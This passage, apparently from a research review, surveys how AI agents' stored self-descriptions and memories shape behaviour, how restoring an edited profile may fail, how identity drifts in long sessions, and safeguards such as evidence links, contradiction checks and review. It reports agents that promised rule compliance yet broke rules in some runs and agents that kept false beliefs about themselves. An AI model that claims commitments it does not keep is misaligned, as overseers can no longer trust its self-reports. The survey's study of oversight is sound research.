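The inference is weaker for a profile that rarely changes. The losses in the puzzle experiments built up over many updates, and the first pass through the 33 puzzles lowered scores by only about three points on average. In the MICROVERSE threshold experiment, few profiles changed, and the agents could always compare the current text with the original. Overfitting may also matter less for an agent with a narrow job. A coding agent that describes itself only in terms of small Python functions has an accurate enough self-model as long as it writes nothing else.

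The advantage of raw records is probably the finding that transfers least well to self-models. A record of a solved puzzle contains a program that the model can adapt to similar puzzles, but traits and failure rates only emerge from comparing many records, including the uneventful ones. An agent with 400 raw records in its prompt would still have to make that comparison each time a question about itself came up, and might do it badly. Some distillation is therefore unavoidable in a self-model.

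Task accuracy is also an indirect measure of whether a self-model is true. If an agent never meets an edge case, the claim "I handle edge cases well" could become false without lowering any score. A direct test would stream the same fixed log of attempts to several copies of an agent, each following a different row of the ablation table. Each copy would keep estimating how often it fails at each kind of task, and researchers would compare the estimates with the log after 10, 100 and 400 updates.

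## How a stored self-description affects behaviour, and whether the effect can be undone

A stored self-description changes an agent's behaviour only if the model acts on it. Nobody has checked whether Hale, the trader in MICROVERSE, behaved differently after rewriting his profile. Other researchers have tested for this effect by changing an agent's self-description and measuring its behaviour afterwards.

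### Instructions work better than traits

The week-long experiment on Moltbook included four agents that differed only in their soul files. Wilson and colleagues found that Oracle, whose file told it to speak rarely, averaged 9 words per post or comment, while Explainer averaged 261. Contrarian used phrases of disagreement about ten times as often per sentence as Oracle. Each file was tested on only one agent. Every scheduled prompt also reminded the agents to follow their files, so the experiment shows what a profile can do under favourable conditions.

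Descriptions of character had less effect on behaviour in *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), a study of 12 models. When prompted to be agreeable, the models described themselves as far more agreeable on a questionnaire. The researchers also gave them moral dilemmas, stated a user's opposing opinion, and counted how often the models changed their answers. The agreeable persona's effect on how often they changed was inconsistent, and close to zero under some wordings. A self-disciplined persona had no detectable effect on risk-taking in a card game.

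The two results are compatible. Oracle's file contained instructions on how to write, whereas Han and colleagues tested whether a trait would spread to other behaviour as it does in people. Describing a model as agreeable doesn't specify how it should respond to a dilemma. In a self-model, "I will check for empty inputs" is therefore probably more effective than "I am careful". Larger models may differ. When Han and colleagues compared self-reported traits with behaviour, most models matched the human pattern about as often as expected by chance (50%), but Qwen3-235B matched it 82% of the time.

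A profile can also make little difference to what an agent chooses to do. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes five agents that spent 30 hours on a simulated island without a soul file and with a shortened system prompt. They took up about the same range of activities as agents with the file. Comparing the range of activities would not reveal a change in manner, where Wilson and colleagues found the largest effects.

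### Restoring the old description

A developer who dislikes what an agent has written in its profile can restore the old version. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, argues that this may not restore the old behaviour, because the agent has been storing memories in the meantime. Tallam distinguishes five layers of an agent that can change: its original training, its later training in how to behave, its self-description, its memory, and any further changes to its weights. A formula expresses how hard each layer is to govern:

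load = rate of change × influence on behaviour × (1 − reversibility) / (visibility + 0.05)

Tallam rates each property from 0 to 1, and the formula gives the self-description a load of 0.02 and memory a load of 0.61. The ratings are illustrative, so the formula expresses the argument but does not test it.

The test was a small experiment with GPT-4.1-mini. The original description instructed the agent to be careful and open about uncertainty, and the edited one instructed it to be concise and decisive. In a memory phase, users repeatedly asked for speed, with requests such as "if there is uncertainty, compress it", and the software decided whether to store them. The agent then answered five questions about risky decisions, such as whether to install a security patch that might break a customer's system. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 7.

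| Condition | Description in the prompt | Stored requests | Decisive style | Awareness of uncertainty | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Careful | No | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Decisive | No | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited, with memory | Decisive | Yes | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Restored | Careful | Yes | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Tallam's residual ratio is the share of the change that remained after the old description came back. The edit and the memory together raised the score for decisive style by 7.0 − 2.0 = 5.0 points. After the restoration, the score was still 5.4 − 2.0 = 3.4 points above the control. The ratio is therefore

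(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

Restoring the description undid about a third of the change. Awareness of uncertainty hardly recovered, since by the same calculation 94% of the change remained ((7.0 − 4.0) / (7.0 − 3.8) = 0.94).

The ratio doesn't show that the edit itself had a lasting effect. GPT-4.1-mini's weights stayed the same throughout, so the restored agent received the same kind of prompt as an agent that had always been careful and had stored the same requests. Apart from chance, that agent would also score 5.4. The edit could have had a lasting effect only by changing what the software stored, and Tallam didn't compare the memories that a careful and a decisive agent would have kept. It's also debatable whether the restored agent was malfunctioning, since it was being quick, as its users had asked.

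### A second test with two models

Tallam's follow-up used GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten tasks and three runs of each, for 240 answers in total. It replaced the judge with two mechanical measures of how far each answer was from the control answer to the same task. The more informative measure is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two answers' embeddings. The other is the number of characters that would have to change to turn one answer into the other, which mostly reflects differences in length.

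| Condition | Distance from control, GPT-4o-mini | Distance from control, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Average characters, GPT-4o-mini | Average characters, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 0 | 1,580 | 1,726 |
| Edited | 0.153 | 0.130 | 508 | 1,530 |
| Edited, with memory | 0.196 | 0.184 | 318 | 818 |
| Restored, with memory | 0.149 | 0.145 | 575 | 1,143 |

For each answer, Tallam divided the distance in the last row by the distance in the row above. The average ratio was 0.78 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5, well above the 0.30 threshold Tallam had set beforehand.

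These ratios are even harder to interpret as a leftover effect of the edit. The memory was a fixed set of 50 short questions and answers about software, which Tallam had written in advance without any agent's input, so the edited description could not have influenced it. The distances also have no direction, so an answer can be far from the control without being any closer to the decisive style. The answer lengths suggest that the memory had its own effect, since Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote shorter answers with the careful description and the memory than with the decisive description alone. The model may have copied the brief style of the 50 items.

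The follow-up also lacked a condition that restored the description and cleared the memory. Tallam acknowledges that without it, the experiment can't distinguish a lasting effect of the memory from the disturbance that any extra text might cause. A planned study of 2,700 answers includes this condition and another with meaningless filler of the same length.

The experiments support the claim that restoring one file may not be enough to reverse a change in behaviour when other stored text encourages it. They don't show that an edited profile leads an agent to write reflections that preserve the edit, because neither experiment contained a reflection loop, in which an agent draws conclusions about itself from its own actions. The first experiment stored requests from users, and the second stored prepared text.

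If an agent's weights stay fixed, restoring all its stored text undoes an edit's effect on behaviour, apart from random variation, because the model then receives exactly the same input as before. In practice, it is hard to find every memory that the edit influenced. Deleting everything written since the edit is safer, but it also removes useful lessons.

### An agent that stopped being Paul

The effect of a profile can also disappear by accident. In February 2026, an assistant named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 in a customised version of OpenClaw, received an ordinary greeting from its user on Discord. The assistant referred to Paul as someone else and said it had no direct access to Discord, although it was replying there. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traced the cause to the software. It had put Paul's profile in the system prompt, the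 part of the input reserved for standing instructions, only on the first turn of a session, so later turns included the conversation history but not the profile.

When the profile was missing after the first turn, 37 of 40 sessions failed in at least one way, compared with none of 20 when it was always present. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the failures came from "heartbeats", automated messages that regularly prompt the agent to check whether anything needs doing. But with the profile in every prompt, repeated heartbeats produced no failures in 46 tests, even when the original conversation was replayed word for word. Without the profile after the first turn, one heartbeat was enough to produce failures, and 15 did no more damage.

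Losing the profile didn't always have this effect. When the preceding turn was a conversation with a person that was rich in Paul's character, none of 20 agents went on to treat Paul as someone else. The history was apparently enough to keep them in the role for a while. However, the human conversation differed from the heartbeat in content as well as in who was speaking, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

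Some agents had reverted without showing it. Ten agents without the profile all replied normally when the greeting didn't mention Paul by name, but all ten said they were Claude when asked who they were. Correcting a confused agent, as Paul's user had done, restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 cases. Even among agents that seemed to have recovered, only 1 of 18 spoke primarily as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 that had the profile throughout. Fraile Navarro revised the scoring of these replies after the coders disagreed, but the original scoring gave nearly the same result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17).

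Putting the profile back in the system prompt restored the agent's identity as Paul in all 25 sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it, including five where the agent had lost the role earlier in the conversation. This rollback may have worked better than Tallam's because no stored text specified a different identity. The results come from one model and one kind of agent software, and the name an agent gives is a narrow measure of its behaviour. Nine of the 37 replies that showed the confusion would not have reached the user, because the delivery software discards replies that contain only a heartbeat acknowledgement.

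### Changes during long coding sessions

An agent's work can change how it presents itself, even if nobody edits its profile. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CONTEXTECHO*, using recordings of real coding sessions. They copied the conversation at a certain point, asked the copy an unrelated question, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched an AI assistant's usual manner.

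After the filler, one model said it had no preferences when asked for its favourite programming language, but after the coding session it chose Python. In one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real conversation than after the filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83 points lower on average, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed. All 23 models read the same transcript, which Claude had produced, so most of them were continuing another model's work.

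The overall size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 recorded sessions, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.165 points, but five judge models disagreed even about the direction of the change. Scores for answers to direct questions about identity stayed close to the maximum. So the models still described themselves as AI assistants but expressed preferences more freely, which could equally count as a change of tone.

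Compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary, had almost no effect on the shift. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points, within the ±0.08 that Ding and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as no change. This is probably because the effect doesn't depend on the details that a summary removes. It was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through a session, and shuffled or unrelated sessions produced a similar shift.

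A reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models back to their usual manner, but it included the sentence "You don't have aesthetic preferences", which practically answers a question about favourites. On other tasks with strict output formats, the reminder helped no more than a neutral text with the same structure. For a self-model, the timing of a reflection could matter more than the drift itself, because if an agent rewrote its profile in the middle of such a session, a passing remark about Python could become a lasting trait.

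### Memory without consistency

In one test, a memory of past events did little to keep agents in character. *Elder-Sim* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated three older adults and three care workers. Each character responded five times to each of ten situations, such as a disagreement with adult children, and the researchers scored the responses on five personality traits. They started with a written profile and added one component at a time.

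| Version | Internal consistency | Stability over repeated tests | Characters told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.702 | 0.856 | 83.3% |
| Memory added | 0.706 | 0.871 | 88.9% |
| Belief structure added | 0.892 | 0.924 | 94.4% |
| Fine-tuning added | 0.940 | 0.958 | 97.2% |

Cronbach's alpha measures internal consistency, and is close to 1 when different signs of the same trait agree. Memory raised alpha by only 0.004, although it helped a little in telling the characters apart. The large gain came from the belief structure, a written account of how a character's history and core beliefs lead to certain thoughts and reactions. For instance, a character might believe that people will reject anyone who asks for help.

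The belief structure is in effect a more detailed self-description, because it specifies how the character should react next time, which a record of what happened does not. The significance tests in the paper don't fit the scores they summarise, but the gain from the belief structure was similar for all five traits (0.18 to 0.20). The effect of the final step, fine-tuning, is harder to interpret because the fine-tuned model was smaller than the system's default model, so model size may have changed too. The scores also measure only what the characters said.

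### Stable words and changed conduct

One way to measure drift is to ask an agent repeatedly who it is and compare the answers. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, turn this into a persistence score. In each of D sessions, the agent describes its identity and goals. F(t) is its description in session t, and d is the distance between two descriptions, for instance between their embeddings:

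persistence = 1/(D − 1) × Σ max(0, 1 − d(F(t), F(t+1)) / (largest distance between any two descriptions + ε))

The sum runs over each pair of consecutive sessions, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means the description never changed.

The score can be high even when a description has changed a lot. Suppose an agent's description changes by the same amount and in the same direction from each session to the next, over 11 sessions. Each step is then a tenth of the largest distance, so every term is 1 − 1/10 and the score is 0.9. The score would be 0.9 whether the description had changed by a few words or completely, because the formula divides by the largest distance.

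A more basic limitation is that the score compares only what the agent writes about itself. In one of Perrier and Bennett's experiments with GPT-4o-mini, agents with and without a retrieval memory both had perfect persistence, but the agents with the memory wrote worse plans. In three of their five identity tests, the agent had perfect persistence even though it failed to give its assigned name and role in the required form, so an agent can evidently repeat itself consistently without matching its profile.

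Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, explain how an agent's answers about itself can stay the same while its behaviour changes. Suppose an agent is meant to be a data analyst that protects privacy. Its software retrieves the role when the task mentions data and the privacy rule when a question mentions privacy. The agent answers correctly when asked about each separately. But if the privacy rule is missing from the prompt when the agent decides whether to share a file, the rule can't influence the decision.

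The 2026 paper therefore proposes two scores. Weak persistence is the share of time windows in which every part of the identity appears at some point. Strong persistence is the share in which all the parts appear in the same step. If the role appears only at even-numbered steps and the privacy rule only at odd ones, weak persistence is 100% and strong persistence is 0%. An agent may also describe itself in ways that don't match its software. For instance, it may say that it never stores personal data even though its memory module saves every conversation.

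Even strong persistence doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. Tallam suggests that restoring the description failed because the parts of the identity were no longer active together. But the careful description was in the prompt for every answer. The problem was that it conflicted with the stored requests for speed, not that it was absent.

### Profile, memory, conversation and training

The most direct comparison of persona and memory comes from *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a society of 50 agents that communicate over three social platforms. Each agent has a fixed persona and writes its own memories. In each of 20 pairs, one agent received either the persona or the memory of the other. Either swap moved the recipient's measured behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's,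 and memory moved it slightly further.

The two figures can't be separate shares of the total, since they would add up to 120%. They probably overlap because each agent had written its memory while acting out its persona, so the memory already contained much of the persona. This is better evidence than Tallam's that an agent's own notes can preserve a character after someone changes the profile. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's reflections about itself, because the notes also cover people, events and plans.

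Memories can also act like instructions in situations where they don't apply. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models whose memories contained preferences such as impatience or saving money. The models chose worse tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. Inside the models, these memories had an effect in the same direction as explicit instructions. This fits the reading that Tallam's restored agent was following its stored requests. *Remembering More, Risking More* examines the related risk that an agent becomes less safe as it accumulates ordinary memories from unrelated tasks.

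The evidence on the current conversation is more mixed. The conversation could keep Paul in character for a turn after the profile had gone, but a single heartbeat could also end the role. In Ding and colleagues' sessions, the conversation mostly changed the models' tone, and a short reminder reversed the change. The conversation's influence seems to appear quickly and to be easy to displace, unless the agent writes it into a file.

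Training determines which character an agent falls back on. Paul, for example, became Claude rather than a third character. Han and colleagues also found that after being trained to follow instructions, models described themselves as more open and less neurotic than before, and gave more consistent answers. On Moltbook, however, changing the model had a smaller effect than changing the soul file. Average length ranged from 92 to 216 words across five models, compared with 9 to 261 across four personalities. Wilson and colleagues had designed the personalities to be as different as possible, so the wider range partly reflects how extreme the files were. A mildly worded profile might have less influence than the choice of model.

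## Design choices that keep a self-model tied to the record

Developers who build on someone else's model can't change its training, but they control how a statement gets into an agent's self-model, how long it stays there and who can remove it. Researchers have proposed safeguards for each of these, mostly in 2026.

### Reflections that cite their records

Du recommends requiring the model to cite episodes for every reflection. For example, an agent that concludes a service is unreliable would have to cite three failed calls. This discourages baseless claims and lets a person trace each claim to its evidence. The cited episodes may still be unrepresentative, and one of the statements cited as evidence of Klaus Mueller's dedication was itself an earlier reflection.

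Lee and colleagues tested evidence links directly with WikiTrace, a system that links each lesson to the full log of the attempt behind it and to a summary of why that attempt succeeded or failed. The agent starts with all the lessons in its prompt and an instruction to open the linked log when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failure. The comparison agent had the same write-once lessons, which had beaten ExpeL's rules, but not the logs or the instruction.

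WikiTrace raised the average score from 87.0 to 90.2 and cut failures on tasks the agent usually solved without memory from 6.5% to 4.5%. Failures that a judge model attributed to wrong or misapplied lessons fell from 26 to 13. Each task cost 1.17 times as much.

Linking a rule in an agent's memory to the log it came from can help the agent catch errors. For example, ExpeL's memory included a rule that an ALFWorld lamp task ends once the object is beside the lit lamp. The log behind the rule showed otherwise, but the agent had no access to it and failed a task that it could solve without memory.

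Reading the logs explains only part of the gain. WikiTrace's largest advantage, 17.3 points, came when the agent got stuck and looked up a specific fact. But it also beat the comparison agent by 0.6 to 12.4 points, depending on the tasks, in runs where it opened no logs. It reported using fewer lessons in those runs, so the instruction may have helped by making the agent more selective.

Linking a diagnosis to the record doesn't make it correct. WikiTrace derives its lessons from pass-or-fail verdicts alone, and Dixit and colleagues blame such verdicts for false reflections. The designer of a self-model must also choose which records to link. If the claim "I forget to handle empty inputs" links only to the three crashes, a reader won't find the three tasks where the agent handled an empty input correctly.

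### Withdrawing a belief when its record changes

If a developer discovers that the test program had a bug and the function in task 31 was correct, software can follow the evidence links to find every statement that depends on that record. *MemShift* (2026) traces this idea to Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system, which withdraws a belief when its justification fails.

*MemTX* (2026) describes agent software that, when someone retracts a record, revokes the beliefs derived from it and sets aside any summaries and profiles that used it until they can be rebuilt from the remaining sources. The software also reverses actions the agent took because of the record, or logs those it can't reverse. Rebuilding suits a self-model better than deletion because most of the evidence for a claim usually survives. For example, "Failed 3 of 6 tasks with empty inputs" should become "2 of 6".

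Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested a system that gives each memory one of four states. If an agent learns that a hotel is sold out, the record that it had rooms becomes *superseded*. A claim that relied on this record *needs verification*, and a booking decision based on the claim is *historical only*. Unaffected memories remain *active*. The system keeps the original text of every memory, so the agent can still answer questions about the past.

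PACMI correctly answered 99% of 300 questions about 100 invented cases, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Most of the gain came from a separate check for questions that assume an outdated fact. Without that check, PACMI got 50 of those 100 questions wrong instead of 3. When the researchers stopped withdrawals from spreading along the links, errors rose only from 3 to 11 out of 300, and the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six memories, so the model usually saw the new evidence anyway, and the links may matter more in a larger memory. PACMI needed 400 extra model calls, four times as many as the methods with the next-highest number.

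The experiment also supports keeping old records. A method that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past, because it had overwritten the earlier values.

Wang, Liu and colleagues supplied the links between memories by hand. In a working agent, a model or other software would have to record them, and MemTX can't repair a conclusion whose sources weren't recorded. *MemDerive* (2026) reports that current memory systems rarely update conclusions that depend on an implicit change. They also do worse than plain retrieval of raw records on facts that no single record contains, and a failure rate is one such fact. *MemShift* reviews three formats for moving memories between systems. All three record where an entry came from, but only one can record which version of a document the entry used, and that format has no rule for invalidating the entry when the document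 changes.

### Contradiction checks before storage

A check at the moment of writing can keep a false belief out of memory altogether. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose this as part of a framework called SSGM (Stability and Safety-Governed Memory). Software compares each proposed entry with a protected set of core facts and rejects it if both can't be true:

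reject ΔM if ΔM and M(core) together imply a contradiction

Here ΔM is the proposed entry and M(core) is the set of core facts. The check is meant to stop one hallucination from becoming the basis for others. But if a core fact is wrong, the software will reject corrections to it, as it would have done if Gemini's core facts had included "the Publish button is broken". Lam and colleagues acknowledge that strict checking may stop an agent from adapting to real changes, such as a user's new address, and that checking every update slows the agent down.

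The check can also raise false alarms. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that lists possible conflicts broadly, then examines each pair against the original observations and the order in which they occurred. A later conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary, but a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old destination.

Such checks work better on specific claims than on traits. They can catch "My terminal is broken" if the log contains successful commands. A trait such as "I am careful" would pass almost any check, because no single crash contradicts it.

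### Expiry dates and confidence scores

Du describes an agent that wrongly concludes that a service always returns errors with a certain setting. The agent then avoids the setting and never collects the evidence that would correct it. An expiry date would eventually remove the belief and let the agent try again. SSGM includes a formula for how fresh an entry is:

freshness = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the software last retrieved the entry, η sets the time scale and κ sets the shape of the curve. With η at 30 days and κ at 2, freshness falls to 78% after 15 days, 37% after 30 and 2% after 60. The software archives or deletes an entry when its freshness falls below a threshold.

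Because the clock restarts at each retrieval, the agent loses true warnings it rarely needs but keeps false beliefs it uses every day. Du suggests lowering confidence when no new evidence confirms a belief. This suits a self-model better, but it could still remove a note that has been preventing the fault it describes. Where failure would do little harm, the software could run a few tasks without the note before deleting it.

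Du also suggests keeping new entries in a separate store until they pass checks, and calls safeguards of this kind necessary but underdeveloped.

### Labels for where a statement came from

Isabella seemed to absorb an interest in literature from other characters in Smallville, and Claude agents in the AI Village began to doubt their computers after reading Gemini's bug reports. A label on each entry could show whether the agent observed something, inferred it or was told it by someone else. When a user's statement conflicts with the agent's inference, Du would have the software prefer the statement. Lam and colleagues would also require a cryptographic signature proving that an entry came from a trusted source.

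Du's ranking makes sense for a user's preferences, but the log is better evidence of an agent's conduct than the user's opinion or the agent's own. A trusted source can also be wrong, as when the software behind Douglas's agent Alpha gave it a false account of its own memory.

Labels take little space to store, but they have to be preserved when entries are merged. An entry that combines a user's complaint with two observations no longer has a single source, and a model that rewrites it may drop the distinction between them. Neither Du nor Lam and colleagues tested labels. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that could help show how much models need them. The model reads some word pairs in full and completes others itself, then has to identify which words it supplied. If a model can't do this reliably, the software should attach the label when it stores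 the entry instead of asking the model afterwards.

### Human review and rollback

A person can catch errors that automatic checks miss. Anthropic's dreaming feature lets developers compare the old and new memory before accepting a change, and Du reports that some teams learn more from this comparison than from ordinary logs.

The main drawback is the time the reviewer needs. An agent that wrote reflections at the same rate as the Smallville agents, 30 to 45 a day, would produce roughly 900 to 1,350 a month. A reviewer can check "failed 3 of 6" against the log in a minute, but would need much longer to judge a claim about character.

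Rollback limits the damage from errors that get through. SSGM keeps an editable memory for daily use and a permanent log of raw events, which the software can use to correct or rebuild the memory. This requires keeping the whole log, which may contain private information about users. Tallam's experiment suggests that restoring only the profile may not be enough. MemTX removes only what depended on the bad record, which is more precise than restoring everything to an earlier date, provided the links are complete.

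### Learning outside the identity certificate

Hospitals and factories may approve a robot in a specific configuration. If the robot's learning changes that configuration, someone has to certify it again. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) avoids recertification by storing what the robot learns in a separate table.

Their agent has four parts: an identity manifest, a log of events, a table of learned facts and a planner that chooses actions. The manifest is a fixed list of seven fields, one of which represents the robot's registered capabilities. A standard function called SHA-256 turns the manifest into a short code, or hash, that changes if anyone edits a field:

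identity = SHA-256(manifest)

facts = f(log)

The hash stays the same however many facts the robot learns. The proof is that the consolidation function f writes only to the table, which isn't part of the manifest.

The function is ordinary software with no language model in it, and each pass has five steps:

1. Read the events logged since the last pass.
2. Extract the skill, object, setting and outcome from each event.
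3. Group the events that share a skill, object and setting.
4. Calculate counts, success rates and typical parameters, such as grip force.
5. Write one row per group to the table, replacing the old row.

In the paper's example, a robot drops glass cups three times at a grip force of 15 newtons and holds them twelve times at 25. The resulting table row lists 25 newtons as the recommended force, with a confidence of 0.83 based on 15 observations. The row links to the latest event, and a record of the pass over the log shows which part contains the other events. The planner can read the table but not edit it. The row includes the number of observations and the conditions, which a sentence such as "I am good with glass cups" would leave out.

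All the tests used invented data. From 1,000 attempts with 800 successes, the software produced one row with a success rate of 0.8. Running it again or shuffling the events changed neither the result nor the hash. The hash did change when the researchers altered a manifest field.

Another test checked whether the facts helped the planner. In its log, the robot had succeeded with about 80% of glass cups and 20% of unknown objects. Without the facts, it attempted all 1,000 grasps and failed an average of 497.5. With the facts, it skipped anything with a confidence below 0.5, and on average attempted 544.4 grasps and failed 109.7. The paper reports 79.8% fewer failures, although these averages imply 78%.

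The robot failed less because it attempted fewer grasps. By the same averages, its successful grasps fell from about 503 to 435, since it could have grasped some of the unknown objects it skipped. It also stopped gathering evidence about them, which is the trap Du describes. Setting the confidence to 1 for every known skill removed the benefit, so the benefit came from the success rates. The method processes 100,000 events in about 0.3 seconds.

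This is a very narrow sense of identity. An auditor can use a matching hash to confirm that nobody has changed the seven fields, but not to check how the agent behaves. A robot that has learned to refuse every unknown object has the same certificate as on its first day. Qin and colleagues accept this and call such a robot "operationally changed" but not "identity-changed". Their design does prevent lessons from rewriting the agent's stated commitments, a protection that matters for self-models.

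The method works only with events that software can count. Qin and colleagues leave free-form lessons to a future version that uses a language model. They would first want the system to record which model and prompt produced each fact, and a person to approve the fact before the planner could use it. The current version also has no expiry dates and treats everything in the log as true.

### Drift as distance from a ledger

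The certificate can detect edits to a few fields, but not a gradual change in the meaning of a memory. SSGM measures this as the distance between the memory and a reference ledger:

drift = 1 − cos(E(M), E(K))

M is the current memory, K is the ledger, and E turns each into an embedding. Ideally K would be the truth, but in practice Lam and colleagues would use the permanent log of observations as K.

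Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and the log's embedding is (0.6, 0.8). After ten updates, the memory's embedding is (0.8, 0.6). Both embeddings have length 1, so their cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and the drift is 0.04. After fifty updates, the memory's embedding is (1, 0), so the cosine is 0.6 and the drift is 0.40.

SSGM would limit drift by regularly correcting the memory against the log. If each update adds at most 0.002 and a correction follows every 20 updates, drift stays below about 0.04, plus any error the correction leaves behind. Without corrections, the limit after 400 updates would be 0.80. The lower limit assumes that the corrections work, and this assumption most needs testing. SSGM is a conceptual proposal, and Lam and colleagues list its predicted benefits as hypotheses for future experiments.

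Embedding similarity doesn't reliably measure whether a self-model is accurate. "I usually check for empty inputs" and "I rarely check for empty inputs" would probably have similar embeddings, although one of them is false. A short, accurate summary could also have an embedding some distance from that of a long log.

### Identity facts on demand

In Smallville, the software repeatedly inferred an agent's character from its memories. *ID-RAG* (Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues, 2025) stores the character separately, as a network of facts such as "Alice is politically conservative". Before each action, a model selects the relevant kinds of fact, and the software adds the matching facts to the prompt.

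The researchers tested this in a simulated mayoral election that lasted seven game hours, with hand-written identities for the two candidates, Alice and Bob. At the last step, the candidates answered 20 questions about themselves, and the researchers scored how closely the answers matched the correct ones. With GPT-4o mini, Alice scored 0.51 when her identity was inferred from memories and 0.58 with ID-RAG, while Bob's score rose from 0.52 to 0.60. The correct answers came from the same stored facts that the agents could consult during the quiz, so the result mostly shows that the lookup works.

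The simulations also finished 19% sooner with GPT-4o and 58% sooner with GPT-4o mini, apparently because the agents got stuck in fewer repetitive conversations. Loading all the identity facts every time was even faster with GPT-4o, but with GPT-4o mini it took 409 minutes, compared with 218 for retrieval, so the weaker model seems to have benefited from a shorter self-description. These figures are averages of four runs. The identities stayed fixed because Platnick and colleagues hadn't implemented the step that would update them.

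An agent's behaviour can change even when the text of its self-model stays the same, especially if the underlying model changes. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same profile of a rule-abiding assistant, with invented memories of resisting pressure. In workplace dilemmas, the profile raised one model's compliance with the rules by 5.8 percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other two. Every model promised strong compliance in every run, but each broke the rules in 3% to 6% of runs. Adding an instruction to stay true to the documented identity made no measurable difference.

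### Learning versus staying put

All of these safeguards face what researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma. A self-model that can learn from experience can also learn something false, but preventing it from changing will eventually leave it out of date. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) makes this point about evidence checks, which prevent damage but can also hold back useful updates whose support nobody has yet certified.

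The best balance probably depends on the kind of statement. Failure rates and facts about the agent's situation should change with the log, preferably by counting. Commitments are decisions about how the agent should act, so there is a good case for letting only people change them. Traits are the hardest to justify storing, because few of these safeguards can test them.

The table summarises the main choices. Most of the evidence comes from tests on tasks, so the effects on self-models are partly inferences.

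| Design choice | Likely effect on the self-model | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A lower threshold leads to earlier and more frequent revisions, which may not be better ones | Weak: one short run per setting by Ng and colleagues |
| Evidence links | The agent and reviewers can check claims, and software can withdraw them when records change | Moderate for checking task lessons (Lee and colleagues); weak for withdrawal (Wang, Liu and colleagues) |
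| Update rule | Repeated rewriting tends to lose conditions and counts; recalculating from the log preserves them | Moderate for the harm from rewriting, mostly from puzzles; only invented data for recalculation (Qin and colleagues) |
| Retention of raw records | Later correction and rebuilding remain possible, but the agent still needs some summary of its tendencies | Moderate for task performance; no direct test on self-descriptions |
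| Editable or fixed profile | An editable profile can learn or drift; a fixed one does neither, and its influence depends on the model | Weak: small tests of fixed profiles (Platnick and colleagues, Kang and colleagues) and no direct comparison with editable ones |
| Source of judgement | Outside tests can expose false beliefs about success; a bare pass or fail still leaves the cause to guesswork | Fairly strong for task performance; moderate for the difficulty of diagnosing causes |
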